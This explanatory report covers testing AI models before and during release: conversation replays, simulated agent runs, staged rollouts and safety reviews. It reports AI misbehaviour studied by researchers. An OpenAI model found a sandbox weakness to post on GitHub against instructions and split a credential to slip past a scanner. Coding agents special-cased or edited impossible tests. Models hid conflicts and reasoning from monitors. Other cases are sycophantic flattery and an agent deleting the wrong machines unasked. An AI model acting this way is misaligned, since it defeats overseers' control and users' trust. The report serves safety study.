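### Finding misbehaviour that nobody has listed

Calculator hacking was also the audit's one success. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers know of no other significant new misbehaviour in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. They later ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, and it found the problem. The old conversations didn't need to contain an example, because ordinary questions were enough to bring the behaviour out. But this is only one case, and the problem was fairly common and one the team already knew about.

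The audit of real conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. The researchers calculate that this rules out any new kind that occurs in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming the audit reliably detects anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample of 700,000. They did not test that assumption.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of a related tool, an AI monitor that grades the severity of coding agents' behaviour from 0 to 4. To imitate an unknown problem, the researchers removed one category at a time from the monitor's instructions, then gave the monitor known examples of that category. It still graded 95% of the serious cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed levels 3 and 4, so the monitor could flag a new problem without a person reviewing it. OpenAI was developing further checks for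 unusual cases at the lower levels.

### Whether models take a replay for a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and most tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked it to label each as real use or a test. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the records from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. OpenAI reports a rate of 5.1% for replayed conversations.

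The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on format cues, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

The researchers also searched the model's reasoning for signs that it was responding to a test. In two groups of tests designed to provoke scheming or reward hacking, explicit mentions of being tested appeared in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. Reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model appeared in 62% and 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. On all three measures, the rates in replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

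This is good evidence that real prefixes remove the most obvious clues. But it covers only the easiest case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had started itself. In an actual forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversations, and it might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

### Replaying an agent's work

A replay is harder to set up when the model acts through tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each can depend on files or online services that have changed since the original conversation. Connecting an unreleased model to the real services could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' replies.

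They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. The original agent ran on GPT-5.4, and the replay used GPT-5.5. To measure realism, they showed an AI judge the shared beginning of a task and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. With no extra help for the simulator, the judge chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator four aids:

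- the record of the original task, so that an identical call could get an identical reply, including any errors
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and the replies to them
- read-only access to online services.

With all four, the judge chose the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Liu and colleagues found that language models are bad at keeping track of changes to stored data. The copy of the code probably helps with this, because ordinary software could make many of the changes itself.

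The researchers also tested whether the simulator reproduced the real rate of misbehaviour, since a simulation can fool a judge and still get that rate wrong. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use. The simulator works less well when a new model takes a very different path, because it can reuse fewer calls from the original record. OpenAI reports that in the later test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge chose the simulated run 42% of the time. That judge was also a newer model, so the simulation may have been less realistic or the judge better.

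The same replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take serious actions that its users would not expect and would strongly object to. Monitoring of its actual use inside OpenAI showed increases of a similar size. In one case, an employee authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it deleted work on three others without asking.

### Public conversations as a substitute

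Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that people had agreed to share in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The new models replied to 100,000 of the conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When two models were compared, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

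The average hides large differences between categories. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) included two more models and found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat has little material of that kind. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

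Public data allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and an OpenAI model judged the replies. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. This is surprising, since Petri tests for serious misconduct, while WildChat consists of ordinary and mostly very short conversations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may largely measure common failings such as invented facts, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about serious misconduct. They acknowledge that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models.

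### Failures that a replay is likely to miss

A replay can find only failures that occur in its sample. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a sample of 1 million is

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

and the audit would still have to notice that one case. Even a clean run would only support an upper limit of about 3 in a million, by the 3/*n* rule. At 10,000 requests a day, the refund shop would meet such a failure about once in three years, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would meet it ten times daily. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and it continues to use adversarial tests for rare, severe failures. Developers could also use importance sampling to estimate the rates of such failures, but Williams and colleagues leave that to future work.

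Replaying old conversations also can't test new abilities. If the shop's next agent can cancel a delivery already on the road, last month's customers will rarely have asked for that, so replaying more of their messages won't show how the agent uses the ability. The problem is worse for a much more capable model, because people will give it tasks they would never have given the old one.

Another limit is that graders may need to see the model's reasoning to identify some kinds of misbehaviour. For example, a false statement is a fabrication if the reasoning shows that the model knew it was false, but otherwise it may be an honest mistake. In the WildChat experiment, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for such categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold. The difference was not statistically significant, but forecast errors could be larger if a model omits its intentions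 from its reasoning or disguises them.

This concern applies to OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. The improvement may well be real, since most of the evidence for evasion comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade its monitors, and Astra also did better on other alignment tests. But if the flags depended on the model's reasoning, as they did for GPT-5.6, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that was harder to see. A September 9 note in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its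 alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Finally, replaying single replies doesn't show how people respond to the new model. Suppose the new refund agent asks for a photograph in cases where the old one gave refunds immediately. Each request looks reasonable to a grader, but half of the customers might give up, and others might send the same picture for every claim. The recorded conversations don't contain these reactions, so the shop can learn about them only by letting some customers use the new agent.

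## Small-scale trials and staged release

In a staged release, the shop gives the new refund agent to a small share of customers and widens access if no problem appears. As a more cautious first step, the shop can have the agent work on real requests without answering customers.

### From shadow running to full release

In shadow running, the new agent receives a copy of each live request and writes a reply, which the shop records, but the customer gets only the old agent's reply. Both agents read the order at the same moment, so the shop avoids the out-of-date records that can spoil a replay. The engineer has to replace the new agent's payment tool with a stand-in, or both agents would pay. Once the two agents decide differently, the live records follow only the old agent's decision, so the new agent's later steps start from a situation it would not have created. The test also can't show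 how customers would react to the new agent's replies, because they never see them.

The next step is to give the new agent a share of the traffic. A short program can turn each customer's account number into a number from 0 to 99 and send everyone with a 0 to the new agent. This selects about 1% of customers and gives them the same agent on every visit. If the shop assigned each request separately instead, a customer refused by one agent could write again and reach the other.

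If the shop chooses at random which customers get the new agent and compares them with those who keep the old one, the trial is a randomised comparison, often called an A/B test. Without random choice, other differences get mixed up with the agent's effect. For example, an agent introduced in the week after Christmas will pay more refunds than the old one did in early December, however good its decisions are.

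Such comparisons need many customers. Suppose 2% of customers complain about the old agent's decisions, and the shop wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2.5% with the new one. If it splits customers evenly between the two agents, it needs about 14,000 in each group, which takes three days. If it sends 1% of customers to the new agent, that group needs about 7,000, because the shop already knows the old agent's complaint rate almost exactly. Reaching that number takes about 70 days.

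If the trial goes badly, the shop rolls back the release, returning everyone to the old version. This is quick only if the old version is still running and can read the current data. A rollback can't undo what the new version did, such as payments it made or messages it sent.

A developer can also start with organisations it selects. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use and for building into other products on November 17, 2026, and brought a conversational version of Sol to ChatGPT six days later. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a plan to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the earlier GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities before release. Selected organisations can supply expert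 reports and accept conditions on use, but they aren't a random sample of users. A bank's security team will rarely ask a model for advice about a divorce, so a low failure rate there is weak evidence of how the model will perform with the public.

### What a small trial buys

The double-refund fault affects 1 request in 1,000, or 10 a day at full traffic. Suppose the shop's staff need to see five wrong payments before they recognise a pattern, and then need five days to stop the agent. If *k* is the number of failures they need to see, *r* the number of failures a day at full traffic, *f* the share of traffic on the new agent and *T* the number of days it takes to stop it, then

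days until noticed = *k* / (*f* × *r*)

total failures = *k* + *f* × *r* × *T*

| Share of traffic | Days until noticed | Total failures | Cost at $80 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 55 | $4,400 |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | $800 |
| 1% | 50 | 5.5 | $440 |

The five failures that alert the staff happen whatever the size of the trial. A smaller trial reduces only the failures that happen after the staff notice the fault and before they stop the agent, and it makes them notice later. The shop could avoid nearly as many failures by stopping the agent faster. In a full release, the staff would notice the fault in half a day, and if they could stop the agent within an hour of noticing, there would be about 5.4 failures in total. An automatic check of the ledger for duplicate payments could reduce that number further by alerting the staff at the first failure.

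A small first stage is most useful against frequent faults. If the new agent mishandles one request in ten, a full release causes about 5,000 failures before anyone stops it, while a 1% trial causes 55 and reveals the problem in half a day. Developers therefore usually widen access in steps. Five days at 1% of traffic give 500 requests, so a fault that affects at least 1 request in 100 would cause at least five failures on average. Five days at 10% would produce five failures on average from a fault that affects 1 in 1,000. The double-refund fault would probably get through the first stage and show up in the second.

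### Harms that a small trial misses

The table assumes that staff notice every failure. Customers who receive a refund twice have little reason to write in, and many whom the agent wrongly refuses will give up. If one in 20 affected customers complains, five complaints represent 100 failures. A full release then causes 150 failures before the shop stops it. A 1% trial still causes about 100, and the fifth complaint arrives after 1,000 days. A clerk who reviewed a random half of the trial's 100 daily requests would find a failure about every 20 days, compared with one complaint every 200 days.

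Some harm also takes longer to develop than a trial lasts. Customers might take several months to discover that the agent accepts any claim of a lost parcel, and a two-week trial would end before false claims began to rise.

Even one failure may be too many when the harm is irreversible. If the agent sends a customer's new address to a violent former partner, neither a rollback nor the small size of the trial helps that customer. The shop has to prevent this beforehand, for example by giving the agent access only to the addresses it needs.

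Other harms appear only at scale. If a customer finds a wording that always gets a refund from the new agent, each person it works for might pass it on to four others who try it. In a 1% trial, an average of only 0.04 of those four people reach the new agent, so the trick dies out. At full release all four do, and the trick spreads. It starts to spread once the new agent handles more than a quarter of the traffic, so a smaller trial will show only a few isolated cases.

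### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests that the update passed. The results of automated evaluations were generally good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to release the update because users had liked it.

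A much larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, because the test measured approval through ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. The update had also trained the model on the same kind of feedback, by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

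The release ran from Thursday, April 24 to Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the effect. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a great many people could have used the faulty version that weekend.

A slower release would have reduced that number, but it might also have delayed the discovery. OpenAI does not explain why two days of full use revealed what the small trial had missed. One possible reason is that after the full release, users could compare strange answers with each other, while someone who got a flattering answer in the small trial had little to compare it with.

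The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' impressions. OpenAI agreed that it had decided wrongly, and it promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a release even when it can't measure them precisely. That is reasonable, but it is hard to turn a vague sense that something is off into a rule, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had the same feeling about updates that turned out fine. Its more specific plans were to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, to run an earlier trial with users who volunteer to give direct feedback. Volunteers can explain what a thumbs-up leaves out, though they may differ from other users.

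### An AI shopkeeper in simulation and in an office

A trial can also show what a simulation left out. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, ordered stock from simulated suppliers by email and set the prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried the task, but its worst run ended with less than the initial $500. Every model sometimes lost track of a delivery or got stuck in irrelevant activity. In one run, Claude mistook the daily fee for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

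Anthropic and Andon Labs then let a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's account of the trial, reports that the shop lost money. The model ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Employees also talked it into giving discounts. After one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the employee discount, it announced an end to discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

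*Vending-Bench* could not have revealed this weakness, because a formula decided how much its simulated customers bought at each price, and they never asked for favours. The office trial exposed the model to bargaining while risking only the value of some snacks and metal cubes. Its customers weren't typical either, as many enjoyed trying to trick an AI model and knew better than most people how to do it.

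In a later phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models had better tools for tracking costs and customers, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop mostly stopped losing money and opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic also added another AI model as a manager, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The shopkeeper was also ready to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions, until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

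### A long-running model inside OpenAI

AI companies usually let their own employees use a new model before the public does. In 2026 OpenAI did this with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the employees' use, though limited and monitored, revealed behaviour that the company's evaluations had missed. The model often kept trying when it met a restriction in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, whereas earlier models would stop.

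In one task, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. Its user had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the task's public instructions were to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then published its result on GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked the model for using an access credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. Either piece might look harmless to a check that examines one action at a time.

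OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new evaluations from the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. To test the monitor, engineers replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the remaining ones to be of low severity. In one of these, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out, so the low rating seems partly due to luck.

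OpenAI then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards after several weeks. Outsiders can't calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from this without knowing how many tasks the model performed in that time. Engineers also built the safeguards in response to the same situations that were replayed, so success in the replays is weaker evidence about other kinds of problems.

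The case shows that a trial inside a company can affect people outside it. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One came from another company's test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had read the post and used the discovery. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares such incidents to a new aeroplane that falls on bystanders during a test flight. According to the article, OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

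### Reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, sets out three stages for the company's models. Researchers first train and test a model in sandboxes. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally the company releases it to outside people and organisations. A model needs to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

OpenAI's protections change because the model gains more access at each stage. During research, the model has no live internet access, and OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring because it can't yet trust the model's behaviour. Once employees use it, the model can reach the wider internet, internal messages, code and infrastructure, so its own behaviour and live monitoring matter more. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives these details in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, its summary of OpenAI's post. Internal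 use therefore increases the possible harm from each failure, even though few people use the model at that stage.

OpenAI has also tried to shorten the time it takes to stop a model. IT之家 describes a central control that can halt further output from research work within 35 seconds of an order, but somebody must first decide to give that order. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff should then pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm. These two steps could take an hour, which is as long as the model in the GitHub case needed to find a way out of its sandbox.

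The value of a review depends partly on who can block a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for dangerous capabilities, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In November 2026, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models and safeguards from within the company.

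Their access is narrower than the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive promised evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff and that none can read the internal Slack (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Without access to Slack, assessors might miss informal doubts among staff, like those OpenAI overruled before the GPT-4o update.

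### Safety cases

A reviewer also needs something definite to review. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this document would be a safety case, the kind of structured argument from evidence that the UN rules require for driverless cars.

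The refund shop could write a small one for its 1% trial. Its main claim might be that the new agent can't pay out more than $5,000 in wrong payments. This would rest on two further claims, that the payment tool blocks the agent from paying more than $1,000 a day and that staff will stop the agent within five days of the first wrong payment. An integration test provides evidence for the first, and a rehearsal with a planted error does so for the second. A reviewer can then challenge each claim separately, asking whether the cap holds if 50 requests arrive in the same second, or whether staff would recognise a wrong payment that looked unlike the planted one.

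The shop's argument works even if the model behaves badly, because it depends on the cap and the staff. The corresponding argument for a powerful model depends partly on what the model tends to do. Apollo Research plans to assess four claims about OpenAI's models, which Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions
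- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about internal use rests largely on the claim about detection, because finding no attempts would mean little if a model could hide its reasoning from monitors. The assessors should therefore check the evidence for detection first.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express, they apply only to reinforcement learning and not to internal or external deployment, so they don't replace later reviews.

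### Smaller training runs as trials

The UK's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A developer can respond by starting with a smaller training run, much as the shop starts with 1% of its customers. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it conducted smaller ones, according to its statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It used the smaller runs to assess the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models act as their developers intend. It had also paused such training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July and there were early signs that Astra might have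 critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by September 1 the company had concluded that Astra did have such abilities.

Small runs can predict some properties of large ones very well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. The researchers assumed that the loss *L* depends on the amount of computing *C* used in training:

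*L*(*C*) = *a* × *C*ᵇ + *c*

OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss by fitting the formula *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *C* is the computing used in training, to runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. Because *b* is negative, the loss falls towards *c* as computing increases. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing.

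Other abilities were harder to forecast. The report gives the example of a test of whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Larger models had done worse on this test than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that an ability can also seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers measure it. If a task needs 30 correct steps in a row, and larger models raise the success rate per step from 80% to 90% and then 98%, success on the whole task goes from 0.1% to 4% and then 55%. A developer who measured only completed tasks would see almost no sign of the ability in the small models.

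Breaking out of a sandbox is a task of this kind. OpenAI's earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, so counting their escapes would have given little warning of the model that kept trying for an hour. The developer might learn more by counting how many ways around a restriction each model tries before it stops, because that number can rise long before any attempt succeeds. Jones and colleagues' method for forecasting rare failures doesn't solve this problem, because it predicts how the same model will behave over more queries, not how a larger model will behave. Smaller runs can still test the safeguards, for example whether the monitor raises an alert and whether the stop control works.

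### EU rules for real-world tests

The EU's AI Act also provides for limited trials by requiring member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it. These sandboxes are legal arrangements, not isolated computing environments. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, gave national authorities until August 2, 2027 to establish at least one each, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). The EU's AI Office may also create one at EU level, with priority access for smaller companies.

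Companies can also test some high-risk systems in real conditions outside a regulatory sandbox. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains this option partly by how complex taking part in a sandbox can be. The original Act allowed such testing for systems that count as high-risk because of their purpose, such as software that screens job applicants. The Omnibus extended the rules on real-world testing, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* dates the new provisions from August 2, 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the main obligations for high-risk systems come later, on December 2, 2027 for those defined by their purpose and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products.

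The AI Act sets conditions for testing high-risk systems outside a regulatory sandbox. An authority must approve the plan, and the test may last up to six months, extendable once by another six. Participants must usually give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. An ordinary refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the shop could run its trial without meeting these conditions.

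### Users as test subjects

OpenAI argues that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use and that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. If that is right, the first release of a system is always an experiment on its users, and a company that skips a small-scale trial runs that experiment on all of them at once. A limited release exposes fewer people to failures and makes it more likely that someone is watching when they occur.

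Critics can accept all this and still object that the company turns its users into test subjects. These users bear the risk, while the company and later users get most of the benefit. They often don't know they are taking part. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It later recognised that many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. People who asked that weekend about leaving a job or stopping a medicine had not agreed to test a change in the model's personality.

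The objection is weaker when the company can put things right. The refund shop can tell customers they are dealing with a new agent, let them ask for a clerk instead and repay anyone the agent wrongly refused. It can't easily compensate for a leaked address, and OpenAI can't reverse a decision that a flattering answer encouraged. The more serious the possible harm, the more a developer needs to learn from simulations and replays before it involves real people. Gradual release also helps little if the most important failure can occur only once the system has far more power than any trial gave it.

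Consent can't protect people who never use the system. Hugging Face, for example, had not joined OpenAI's tests when the agents broke in. Keeping a model inside the company is not a complete solution either. OpenAI and Anthropic employees have discussed doing this with some of their most capable unreleased models, but Anthropic told the news site Axios that it does not remove the risks, Exame reports.

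## When a system is trained or selected on its tests

OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update measured the same kind of approval that the company had trained the model to seek. Developers do something similar, usually less visibly, whenever they test a system, change it in response and run the same test again. The 3/*n* limit after a clean run assumes that the test conversations did not influence the agent. If they did, the agent may pass only because it fits those conversations.

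### Picking the best of many

A test score can mislead even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose the engineer writes 100 versions of the refund agent's prompt and scores each on the same 400 messages. All the versions are equally good and decide correctly 90% of the time. Their scores still differ by luck, with a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points. The best of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations too high, so the winner appears to get about 93.8% right. On 400 new messages it would score about 90% again. The engineer's choice alone added 3.8 points.

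With 10 versions the overestimate would be about 2.3 points. Using four times as many messages halves it.

Selection is still worthwhile if the versions really differ. If their true success rates also have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the winner scores about 5.3 points above the average, and about half of that lead is real. The engineer can use the 400 messages to choose a version but needs new messages to measure its success rate.

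### Discarding a model or retraining it

Training models against a test changes them, whereas using the test to select among them does not. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models and 20% of them have a hidden fault, such as approving any refund once the customer mentions a lawyer. A test catches 80% of the faulty models and passes all the sound ones. It therefore passes 800 sound models and 40 faulty ones, and fails the other 160.

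If the developer discards the models that fail, the faulty share of those that pass is

40 / (800 + 40) ≈ 4.8%

If the developer instead retrains the 160 until they pass, all 1,000 models pass. Suppose retraining removes the fault in half of the 160 and merely conceals it from the test in the other half. The faulty share is then

(40 + 80) / 1,000 = 12%

The result depends on the share of caught faults that retraining conceals, which is 50% here. If retraining removed every caught fault, 4% of the models would be faulty, a slightly smaller share than with discarding. If it concealed every caught fault, 20% would be faulty, the same as with no test. Retraining leaves a smaller share of faulty models than discarding only if it conceals fewer than about 5% of the caught faults.

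Matt MacDermott makes this argument in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay about testing whether AI models are aligned. He compares two people who each want to give £1 million to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a phrase and pays the first one who can. That person very probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the phrase and the prize, so anyone can look up the translation before they reach him.

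Discarding models that fail the test has limits too. One commenter on the essay objects that the outcomes of different training methods may be strongly correlated. If all 1,000 models learned the same fault from the same data and the test catches it in 800, the 200 that the developer keeps are still faulty. Discarding is also expensive when one training run takes months. In practice, developers use what they learn from a failed model to design the next one, which somewhat favors models that pass the test despite having the fault, though less than training on the test directly.

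Others think MacDermott's contrast is too sharp. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to him, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of alignment, and suggests training on some and holding others back. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training on imperfect measures can help produce the desired behaviour. Both arguments are compatible with the calculation, because they amount to claims that the concealed share is sometimes low.

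An experiment supports the view that the rate of concealment varies. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained small language models with rewards that depended partly on a lie detector. Some models became honest, while others mostly lied and evaded the detector, depending on the detector's accuracy and how freely training let the model explore and drift from its original behaviour. The rewards favoured an undetected lie over the truth, so the experiment doesn't show how often concealment would arise in ordinary training. A developer who retrains a system without measuring the rate of concealment can't tell whether the faulty share is nearer 4% or 20%.

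### Passing a test without doing the task

Reward hacking isn't confined to programming, and ChatGPT's calculator hacking may be an example of it. But it is easiest to measure in programming, where models often work against automatic tests. Suppose the engineer asks a coding agent to write the function that calculates the refund limit, but mistypes one expected result. The test for order A17 now expects $50 instead of the correct $40. No correct function can pass. The agent could report the mistake, or it could add two lines:

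```
if order_id == "A17":
    return 50
```

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested coding models on tasks with contradictions like this. It used 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in open-source software, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles. A language model made two versions of each task, one by changing a single expected result in the tests and the other by adding a check that contradicted an existing one. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers made sure that the original human fix failed the altered tests.

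The model had instructions to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if it found one that contradicted the specification. Since only a solution that violates the specification can pass, the pass rate measures how often the model cheats. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory checks, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench puzzles with one changed result.

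Some models edited the tests despite the instruction. Others wrote code that recognised a test's input, or that counted its own calls and changed its answer on the second call. GPT-5 once created a value that compared equal to any text, so two contradictory checks both passed.

The researchers also tried several ways to reduce cheating. On the puzzles with contradictory checks, strict instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3, another OpenAI model, still cheated 33% of the time. On the corresponding SWE-bench tasks, letting the model stop and ask for a human lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them, but not from writing special cases like the one for order A17. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

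AI monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42 to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case, a monitor accepted a model's claim that it had broken the specification to preserve "backward compatibility".

### Newer models

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) repeated the idea with 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, though it had never chosen a shortcut when asked what it would do in hypothetical dilemmas. The three models that cheated in the main experiment recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time, but clearly disclosed it in their reports only 27% of the time.

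The instructions were ambiguous, because they told the agent to follow the specification but also made passing all the tests the condition for acceptance. When the researchers added a sentence giving the specification priority, none of the seven models they tried cheated in 280 attempts. Much of the cheating may therefore have been models choosing between conflicting instructions without telling the user. Ambiguity explains less of the *ImpossibleBench* results, because GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of the contradictory SWE-bench tasks under strict instructions.

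Different tests of reward hacking also give very different rates for the same models. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran *ImpossibleBench* on four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and found cheating rates of 78 to 100%. On another benchmark, *EvilGenie*, the same models cheated at most 2% of the time.

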